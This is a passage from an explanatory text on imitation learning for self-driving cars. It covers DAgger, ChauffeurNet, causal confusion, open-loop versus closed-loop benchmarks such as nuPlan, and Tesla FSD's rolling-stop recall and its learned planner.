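A more direct remedy is to collect examples in the situations that the policy's own driving leads to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

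1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy drive, mistakes included, and record every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the decisions, so that the policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless positions.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations, and store the expert's answer as the label, whatever the policy did.
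4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, about 1,000 examples. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. They saw a similar effect in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration started from that position.

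DAgger's bound can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Let $e'$ be the policy's error rate in the situations its own driving produces. Over a drive, the policy makes $Te'$ errors on average, including any that follow from earlier ones. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most $uTe'$, plus a small constant for imperfect training. If an expert could always correct the car's mistake within two seconds, $u$ would be 20 steps, and the extra cost in the one-minute example would be at most about $20 \times 600 \times 0.0001 = 1.2$ steps instead of 36.

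That calculation generously uses the same error rate as before. A DAgger policy has to fit awkward positions as well as ordinary driving, so $e'$ may be higher than $e$. Whether the car can recover from a mistake matters even more. If a wrong action puts the car into a wall, no expert can undo it, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

The method is also harder and more dangerous to use with real drivers. The game puts a kart back when it falls off the track, but on a road somebody has to let an unfinished policy make its mistakes in a real car, then retrain it and repeat the process. The labels are also awkward to collect, because a driver in the car would have to keep turning a wheel that the car ignores, and people steer by watching how the car responds. Labelling the recordings afterwards avoids the danger but means judging a steering angle from a video. A safety driver's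 takeover provides a real correction, but usually before the car has reached the positions that most need one. In *Learning to Drive* (2018), a post about its own imitation research, Waymo explained that it did not want expert drivers to get into near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover.

### ChauffeurNet's view of the road

Waymo's researchers instead generated the missing examples by computer. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network on the equivalent of about 60 days of continuous expert driving, excluding highways and long stops. They report this as 30 million examples, but their description of the dataset gives about 26 million.

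ChauffeurNet takes a stack of simple overhead images as input instead of raw sensor data. Separate perception software detects the surroundings, and a program draws them in images covering 80 by 80 metres, with 20 centimetres to a pixel. One image shows the lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs. Others show traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the car itself, boxes marking other road users over the past second, and the car's positions over the past eight seconds. The network outputs a path for the next two seconds as ten points spaced 0.2 seconds apart, and a conventional controller turns the path into steering and braking.

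In the simulated tests, the network received a correct drawing of the scene, so poor perception could not explain why the car left its lane.

Bansal and colleagues had to remove a shortcut before they could study drift. A car that has been slowing for two seconds will probably keep slowing, so a network can predict a human driver's next move from the car's recent motion and ignore the stop sign. This is a case of causal confusion. When such a network drives, there is no human to start slowing the car, so it doesn't stop. The researchers therefore hid the car's past positions in half the training examples. Pomerleau had met a similar problem with ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. ALVINN learned to steer by the ditch, and the van swerved from side to side when it drove the other way.

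With past positions hidden half the time during training, the cloned network stopped for stop signs and red lights and followed straight and curved lanes. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it either hit the parked car or stopped behind it for good, although there was room to pass. It also could not return to its lane if the test started it out of position. It had learned very little from 30 million examples of good driving about what to do after a small error.

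### Perturbed drives and added losses

To make examples of recovery, the researchers altered short stretches of recorded drives. They kept the start and end of each stretch but moved the car in the middle by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the three points and discarded any path that curved too sharply for a car. From the displaced position, the target path leads back to where the human really went. Pomerleau used the same idea, but it is easier to carry out here because redrawing a box in an overhead view requires no new camera image. The altered examples counted one-tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

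Some of the altered paths run into other cars or over a kerb. The researchers kept these on purpose, to go with a second change. They added terms to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. One of them penalises collisions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}B_k(x,y)\cdot O_k(x,y)$$

$W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height in pixels. $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's predicted probability that the car will cover pixel $(x,y)$ at the $k$-th point of its path. $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers that pixel at that moment and 0 otherwise. Their product is above zero only where the car's predicted position overlaps another road user, so training pushes the planned path away from other road users. A similar term penalises overlap with anything that isn't road, and another penalises straying from the shape of the target path, regardless of speed.

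On ordinary logs, the collision term would soon have little effect. Expert drivers didn't crash, so once the network copies them well, its planned paths hardly ever overlap anything. The altered drives keep producing overlaps throughout training, but some of their paths run through obstacles such as parked cars, and the imitation loss still penalises the network for departing from those paths. The researchers tried weakening imitation either by halving its weight for all examples or by switching it off for a random half of them, a method they called imitation dropout.

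This is still supervised learning. The network never drives during training, and the penalties apply to paths it proposes for recorded scenes. In later work, Waymo's researchers combined imitation with rewards from simulated driving.

### Results by scenario

Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the network, adding one change at a time, and let each drive in closed-loop simulation. Each test used 20 variations of one situation. In the first test, a car was parked on the right of a two-way street. In the second, the self-driving car approached a bend off centre and at the wrong angle.

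| Version | Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behaviour cloning, with past positions hidden half the time | Collides in about half of runs, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| M1 | M0 plus altered drives | Collides in about half | Recovers in the slower half of runs |
| M2 | M1 plus the added losses | Collides in about half | Recovers in the slower half |
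| M3 | M2 with the imitation loss at half weight | Collides in about half | Always recovers |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Collides in 10% | Always recovers |

The step from M0 to M1 is the clearest evidence about drift. Only the altered drives were new, yet recovery went from none of the runs to half of them. The added losses made little difference in these two tests until the researchers also weakened imitation, which suggests that the losses and imitation conflicted. M4's remaining collisions with the parked car are hard to judge, because M4 started some variations so fast that perhaps no driver could have passed safely.

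M3 did better than M4 in the hardest runs of a third test, in which the car came up behind a slower one on a straight road. Some versions braked to a standstill and stayed there, and most crashed in the hardest runs, where the difference in speed was greatest. In two of those runs, M4 tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. It had learned to go around obstacles, and apparently did so even where following was the better choice.

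The researchers also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 held-out examples of human driving. M0, the version that could not recover from anything, predicted the human's path more accurately than M4. Every example started from a position that a human driver had reached, so none required a recovery, and M4's recovery training had made it slightly worse at imitating the human.

Waymo then replaced the planner in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with M4 and drove it only on a private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. The network's input covered too short a distance for joining fast roads. The network had not learned U-turns and sometimes planned turns that the car could not make, and its developers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Waymo's road cars at the time used a planner that combined machine learning with explicit reasoning,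 so ChauffeurNet is weak evidence about them, though it is good evidence about behaviour cloning.

### Better demonstrations without synthetic errors

Developers might also prevent gaps in the training examples by choosing more carefully what to record. Kieto's *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (September 2026) explored this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Kieto reports that an early policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten, though no released data support the crash rate.

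For the final version, Kieto wrote a program that controls which situations the recordings cover. It goes through every starting point on the map, works out which turns are possible at the next junction, and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It checks which way the autopilot went and keeps the recording only if the dataset still has too few examples of that turn. This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours of driving. A small network with 1.36 million parameters learned from them by plain behaviour cloning.

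Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours without a collision, on training routes and on others, and that it also managed a town it had never seen. It made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so the result was evidently far from the bound's worst case. The policy sometimes left the road and steered back, although the training data contained no recovery drives. The only off-centre examples came from the start of each recording, where the program had moved the car up to 25 centimetres sideways and turned it by up to 3 degrees.

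These are one person's observations, as Kieto says, with no log of completed routes or count of errors. The roads were empty, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs during recording. At every step, the policy also received 25 points along the centre of the lane, calculated from a perfect map and the car's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate. Some of the training images also had such points drawn on them. These points make it fairly easy to steer back to the lane, so the recoveries may owe more to them than to the choice of demonstrations.

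Kieto also did not compare wide and narrow coverage with everything else held equal, since the later recordings were longer in total as well as more varied. Kieto proposes to train the same network on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the verified recordings, which would at least show how much the quantity matters. Even after careful selection, 89% of the training examples showed the car driving straight ahead, because most of a 30-second recording covers the approach to a junction and the road after it.

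### Training a policy inside a learned simulator

comma.ai went further than either approach and let its policy make its own mistakes in simulation. The company's interest in this was old. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, trained a network to generate road images there, but left the control of a car inside the simulation for future work. Nine years later, the work by Goff and colleagues that went into openpilot did this with both warped recordings and a world model.

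Warping needs an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is, and it generally works only within about 4 metres of the recorded position. Neighbouring cars do not react, and lights look wrong at night. The distortions also grow with distance from the recorded position, so a policy can learn to judge its displacement from image flaws that are absent on a real road. To discourage this, the researchers added noise that limited the visual part of the network to passing on about 700 bits at a time.

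The world model in the main experiments had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. It avoids some of the problems of warping, but it is also inexact. When the researchers moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift.

Either simulator still needs a source of correct actions for positions that no human driver was in. Goff and colleagues trained a teacher network to supply them. Along with the recent images, the teacher receives one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, and it plans a path from the simulated car's current position to where the human driver ended up. If the car has drifted towards the kerb, this path leads back into the lane. The policy drives in the simulator and learns to predict the teacher's action from only the last two seconds of images. This is close to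 DAgger, with a network in place of the human expert. The simulation also varies how the car responds to steering, with delays and wind, so that the policy learns to cope with a car that doesn't follow its commands exactly.

The researchers compared the two resulting policies with one trained by behaviour cloning alone. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with hand-built roads, and started the car slightly off its normal position.

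| | Behaviour cloning | Warped images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

As with ChauffeurNet, the policy with the smallest error on recorded drives drove by far the worst. The two studies used different networks, inputs and simulators, so this result is unlikely to be specific to either one. The tests give less reason to prefer the world model to the older warping method, which did just as well.

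Both simulator-trained policies then drove real cars, controlling only the steering while a conventional adaptive cruise control managed the speed. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on warped images and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The system was engaged for 48% of the distance with the first and 52% with the second. These figures measure how much drivers used the system, and a supervising driver could correct any drift before it became dangerous. Goff and colleagues give no crash figures, and they report no road results for the cloned policy.

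## Cars that learn the wrong cue from driving logs

A car trained by behavior cloning can fail without drifting out of its lane. In experiments in the CARLA simulator, some cars stopped, for example at a red light, and stayed there after the way was clear. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* and traced it to a misleading pattern in the training data. They had already guarded against drift by having a program nudge the steering off course for a fifth of the recording time and including the corrections, but not the nudges, in the training data.

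### Why a stopped car stays stopped

The policy was a single network that took in one camera image shrunk to 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". It needed the speed to learn when to accelerate or brake, because one still image doesn't show how fast the car is moving.

The demonstrations came from an automated driver with perfect knowledge of the simulated town, recorded ten times per second. If it waits 30 seconds at a red light, that produces about 300 examples at zero speed, and in all but the last few the correct action is to stay put. A policy that never accelerates from zero speed is therefore right on about 99% of these examples. The driver is waiting because of the traffic light, but the light takes up only a few pixels, and learning to recognise it improves the score only for the moments when it changes.

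The shortcut does no harm in the recordings, because the automated driver presses the accelerator when the light turns green. The car's speed then rises and correctly predicts that the car will keep moving. When the cloned policy drives, nothing else presses the accelerator. The policy applies no throttle because the speed is zero, so the car stays stopped.

### Ten hours of driving against a hundred

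Codevilla and colleagues built a benchmark called NoCrash to measure such failures. A car has to reach a destination within a time limit, and any significant collision ends the run as a failure. The car drives each of 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The researchers trained separate policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in one town, with 2.9 km of road and four kinds of weather. They then tested the policies in that town and in a second one, in both familiar and unfamiliar weather.

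In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results. The empty town shows the effect of more data most clearly, since there is no traffic to hit or wait for:

| Test conditions, empty town | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
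| New town, training weather | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

A run can time out without the car stalling, so the researchers also counted the runs in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these runs rose with the amount of training data. Greater caution at traffic lights probably doesn't explain the rise, because in the new town and weather the 100-hour policy drove through 78% of red lights, against 64% for the 10-hour policy.

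Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety. All 100 hours came from the same small town, so the extra recordings mostly repeated common situations. In the table, the extra data made driving worse where both the streets and the weather were unfamiliar. That would make sense if the network had memorised what the training town looked like and relied on speed instead when the images no longer helped. The experiment didn't test this directly, and the extra data improved driving in the new town when the weather was familiar.

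Chance also had a large influence on the results. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the researchers trained the same policy 12 times on the same data. They report that success varied by as much as 42% in dense traffic and 23% in the empty town. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut the variation to 4% in the empty town but only to 38% in dense traffic. Of two policies that differed only in the random seed, one ran into other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. A developer who trained only once could have blamed the method for either fault.

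As a remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushed the image-processing layers to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

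### Causal confusion and the brake light

The failure to restart is a case of causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) define in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* as the failure of a cloned policy because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. They also call it causal misidentification. In their example, two identical networks learn to drive from images that include the windscreen. One network's images also show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. The other network has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

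The difference can be written in the notation of causal inference, where $do(\cdot)$ means that somebody sets a quantity by hand instead of observing it:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=p(\text{brake})$$

In the recordings, the driver is almost always braking when the brake lamp is lit. But if a mechanic wired the lamp to stay on, the driver would brake no more often than before. Behaviour cloning learns the probability that the driver brakes when the lamp is observed to be lit. A policy that has to cope with situations created by its own actions needs the probability that the driver brakes when the lamp is forced on, which in general can't be determined from recordings alone.

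More input can therefore make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues showed the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy observed. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio is less certain than the prediction result.

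De Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. If an observation consists of $n$ separate factors, a policy could use any of $2^n$ subsets of them. The researchers train one network on randomly chosen subsets, so that it can act on any of them. They then either let it drive with different subsets and see which earn the highest total reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. A policy that depends on the brake light would soon do badly in the driving trials.

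This worked within tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. In the Atari games, it recovered most of the lost performance when the researchers used rewards, but asking the expert did not work. The method also needs observations that are already separated into factors, and a street scene is not. De Haan and colleagues had to train another network to compress each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers. They did not test the method on driving.

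### How a recorded drive hides the fault

An open-loop test is poorly suited to finding causal confusion, because the recorded driver keeps the misleading cue accurate. A policy that would never restart after a stop if it were driving the car would be wrong in the test for only a few moments after each green light. Once the recorded car sped up, the policy's speed input would rise and its predictions would be right again.

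By 2023 many researchers were testing end-to-end systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving logs, by measuring how far a planned path lay from the one the human drove over the next three seconds. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used camera or lidar data.

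That comparison was flawed because the past path came from the human driver and could reveal the path the model had to predict. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path and kept only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". The average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading camera-based systems, when their planners also received the car's motion. The simpler model did well largely because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct.

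Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs. When they blanked every camera image, VAD could detect nothing, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and halved the reported speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The speed test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car's position three seconds from now does depend on its present speed, so any good planner would change its path if the speedometer reading changed. The small effect of blanking the images is harder to explain as good planning. The cameras did contribute something, since blanking them raised the rate of predicted collisions from 0.33% to 0.54%, but the standard error measure changed little.

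Even a better measure can miss some failures. Li and colleagues added a count of planned paths that run into the kerb, and the network without cameras did worse on it than VAD or UniAD. But when they set VAD's speed input to zero, its kerb score improved because it planned to stay still.

### Learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark allows a more direct comparison, because it tests the same planner in open and closed loop. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,300 hours of real driving. Planners receive correct positions for everything around the car, so the benchmark doesn't test perception. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, leaving the road, speed limits and comfort during 15 seconds of driving. Other traffic either repeats its recorded movements (log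 replay) or reacts to the car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop, log replay | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
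| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned from the car's motion and the lane centre | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The planner that best predicted the human's path was among the worst drivers, and the planner that predicted it worst drove better than every learned one. That planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is a formula for following traffic that was already more than twenty years old:

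$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front, $s^*$ its target gap, and $\delta$ a constant that sets how early it reduces its acceleration. The formula uses the car's speed, as the cloned policies do, but it can't produce their failure to restart. At $v=0$ with a clear road, both subtracted terms are close to zero, so the car accelerates at nearly $a$.

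Dauner and colleagues also added two seconds of past motion to the input of a version of PDM-Open that had received only the car's current state. The open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38.

A hybrid planner doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove. It kept PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and applied a learned correction to the rest. The nuPlan controller follows only the first two seconds of each planned path, whereas the open-loop score covers eight, so the closed-loop scores were identical. An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

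Rule-based planning had some advantages in this comparison. PDM-Closed ranks its options by criteria close to the benchmark's own, and the reactive traffic itself follows IDM. The closed-loop score is also an imperfect measure of good driving. A replay of the human's actual drive scores only 80 in reactive traffic, presumably in part because the other cars no longer behave as they did in the recording. Still, Dauner and colleagues show that PDM-Open imitates human driving well but drives into the verge, which is bad planning under any of these criteria.

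### DriveMLP and the car's own speed

Cloned planners have since outscored IDM. Diffusion Planner, which Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, turns random noise step by step into paths for its own car and its neighbours. It scores about 83 in reactive traffic on the same set of nuPlan scenes. Zheng and colleagues left the car's velocity and acceleration out of its input, citing earlier work in which doing so improved closed-loop driving.

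*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diffusion Planner loses nearly 10 points in closed-loop tests (more than 10 in the appendix) when it receives additional data on its own motion. This data is extra input at each moment, not more recordings to learn from. As in the brake-light example seven years earlier, more information made a cloned planner worse.

Canevaro and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, asked whether the training method was responsible. Their planner, DriveMLP, is a small network of 2.3 million parameters that drives in log replay during training. Its reward measures how closely it keeps to the human's recorded drive:

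$$r_t=0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\,\kappa_t}\right)+0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|v_t-v_t^{*}|}{4}\right)$$

In this formula, $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment. $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved in that time step, so larger gaps are tolerated when the human drives faster. A tiny constant added to $\kappa_t$ prevents division by zero. The car's speed is $v_t$ and the human's is $v_t^{*}$, both in metres per second. A collision, leaving the road or a large difference in speed ends the drive with a penalty.

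This is still imitation, but the policy's reward depends on the results of its own actions. If it stays at a green light while the recorded human pulls away to 10 metres per second, the second exponential falls from 1 to about 0.08, and the first shrinks as the gap grows. The policy loses reward at every step it stands still, whereas behaviour cloning penalised standing still only briefly.

To isolate the effect of the car's own motion, Canevaro and colleagues trained networks with and without its velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The closed-loop scores in log replay were:

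| Network and training | Without own motion | With own motion |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP network, behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| DriveMLP network, closed-loop training | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The same information hurt both cloned networks and helped the one that had practised driving. This fits Canevaro and colleagues' hypothesis that closed-loop training teaches a policy what its speed implies. The 1.3-point loss in the top row is small enough to be chance, given how much Codevilla's results varied between training runs, and the table doesn't report how much these results varied. The 11.6-point gain from closed-loop training is much harder to dismiss as chance.

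In reactive traffic, DriveMLP scored 86.5, ahead of Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner. Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation planner, scored 83.3. In log replay, DriveMLP and Flow Planner both scored 90.4. So careful cloning with a larger network can match DriveMLP when the traffic follows the recording, but DriveMLP does better when other cars respond. Canevaro and colleagues did not compare it with rule-based planners, one of which, PDM-Closed, had already scored 92 in reactive traffic on this set in 2023.

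### Hiding inputs, closed-loop training and wider data

The easiest remedy is to remove the misleading input, which probably helped PlanCNN and Diffusion Planner. But a driver needs to know the car's speed, even though it can also serve as a shortcut. In *DiffE2E* (2025), an end-to-end planner tested in CARLA, removing the car's own state lowered the driving score to 68.9, from about 83 judging by the paper's other figures. DriveMLP also drove much worse without that input.

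Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove only the harmful part. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat the expert's previous action, using a method that needs only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose what to mask by varying a task's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a real cause, but they applied it only to balancing a pole and moving a simple arm. A more recent system, described in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), keeps the speed reading but processes the scene and the car's motion separately before combining them. In closed-loop CARLA tests with corrupted motion data, it scored higher and more consistently than the system it was compared with. This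 looks more promising for real cars than removing the speedometer, although a car that can cope with a false speed reading may still misjudge when to set off.

Closed-loop training deals with the cause more directly, because a policy that relies on a false cue is penalised for the resulting mistakes during training. However, it needs a simulator, which can introduce false cues of its own. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned traffic model by making one car repeat its recorded drive while the model controlled the others. In one scene, the car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A policy penalised for collisions in that simulator could learn not to stop at junctions. By the stricter of two thresholds for a loss of realism, the simulated traffic failed in this or a similar way in about a quarter of 4,393 scenes.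 The log replay used to train DriveMLP has the same weakness.

More varied data can help if it breaks the link between the cue and the action. Another 90 hours of driving in the same town didn't help, because stopped cars in those recordings also nearly always stayed stopped. More useful examples would show a stationary car as the road clears, in many different places, or a car that has stopped for no good reason and needs to move off. Fleet logs can supply the first kind, but competent drivers rarely stop for no reason, so the second kind has to come from simulation or from the policy's own mistakes.

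None of these experiments shows how common the fault is in commercial cars. A robotaxi that stays stopped at a green light may have learned to rely on its own speed, but it may also have failed to detect the light, or it may be waiting for a safety check to clear.

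## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and the habits of human drivers

A cloned policy can break the law even when it stays in its lane and relies on the right cues, because it also copies the recorded drivers' bad habits. Cars running Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) have rolled past stop signs for two different reasons. In 2020 Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed the behaviour. In 2023 a version trained on recordings of human drivers rolled past a stop sign in a public demonstration, although Tesla said that this version contained no code for handling stop signs.

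### The rolling stop that Tesla coded

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a software release to a limited group of owners who were testing FSD Beta. It let their cars pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

1. The function was switched on in the car's FSD Beta profile settings.
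2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. The conditions resemble an engineer's description of when people tend to roll through without stopping. The speed threshold is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, so somebody probably chose it as a constant in metric units.

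Because the rule was explicit, Tesla could tell NHTSA exactly what the function did, and the agency could object before anyone was hurt. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. It met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on a recall on 20 January, and planned to disable the function with an update in early February. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which is expected because the function was working as intended. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, promised that later releases would not contain the function either.

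A year later, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported that NHTSA's own tests had found more violations. Cars had driven straight on from turn-only lanes, entered junctions on a yellow light without proper caution and responded too little to changes in the speed limit. They also sometimes failed to stop completely at stop signs. Tesla agreed to update the software "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had received 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

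Those tests probably used software from after the first recall. If so, deleting the rolling-stop function did not guarantee full stops. Tesla's planner still consisted largely of hand-written rules at the time, and another rule, or late detection of the sign, could have had the same effect as the deleted function.

### Version 12 and the "five-star Uber driver"

By then Tesla was already developing a planner that learned from human driving. Walter Isaacson describes the change in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, in a passage that Greenspun quotes on his blog. The older software identified lane markings, vehicles and signals, then applied rules such as stopping at red lights and not crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The new network learned to choose a path from examples of what people had done in similar situations. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on Tesla's Autopilot team, described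 it to Musk in December 2022 as "like ChatGPT, but for cars", according to Teslarati's preview of the book, *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*.

Training on human driving was attractive partly because people break rules sensibly. In Shroff's demonstration, the trained planner could steer round rubbish bins, debris and upturned traffic cones, even where that meant breaking a traffic rule. A coded planner needs an exception for each such case. But the training data also contains rule-breaking with no such justification. Teslarati mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

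To keep the network from learning bad habits, Tesla used recordings of people only "when they handled a situation well", Shroff told Isaacson. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met that standard. The team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well and became really good after a million and a half.

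The accounts disagree about the total by early 2023. The book, as Greenspun quotes it, gives 10 million frames of video, while Teslarati gives 10 million clips. Ten million frames across 1.5 million clips would average fewer than seven frames per clip, or about a fifth of a second at the cameras' 36 frames per second. Teslarati's figure is therefore more plausible, unless Tesla kept only a few frames from each clip.

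Musk showed the system to the public in August 2023, in a live video of a drive through Palo Alto. According to Kothari (2023), *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none". The car had no code for slowing at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or stopping at stop signs. At one stop sign it slowed but did not stop, and it drove over the painted line. At a traffic light it almost set off on red, and Musk intervened.

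Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, said during the drive that hardly anybody comes to a full stop, citing data that Tesla had analysed. He did not explain how Tesla had chosen its sample or defined a full stop, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the habit is among drivers in general, though better evidence of what Tesla had found in its own recordings. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Together these statements are the closest Tesla has come to admitting that imitation alone would have taught the car to roll through stop signs.

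The incomplete stop is weaker evidence that the car copied human drivers, because it was a single event in software that Tesla had not yet released and had already trained to stop. The car may instead have misjudged where the line was.

### How the choice of clips selects habits

Grading changes what the network learns by changing how often each action appears in the training data. Let $p$ be the share of recorded approaches to a stop sign in which the driver stops fully. Let $g_F$ be the share of full stops that the graders accept, $g_R$ the share of rolling stops that they accept, and $w$ the number of times each accepted full stop counts in training for every time a rolling stop counts. The share of full stops in the weighted training data is then

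$$q=\frac{w\,p\,g_F}{w\,p\,g_F+(1-p)\,g_R}$$

A policy that maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions gets its best score by giving a full stop the probability $q$, unless something in the images lets it tell the two kinds of approach apart. Suppose that one driver in ten stops fully. (This figure is invented for the example, as are the acceptance rates.)

| Selection of clips | Share of full stops in training, $q$ |
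|---|---|
| No selection | 10% |
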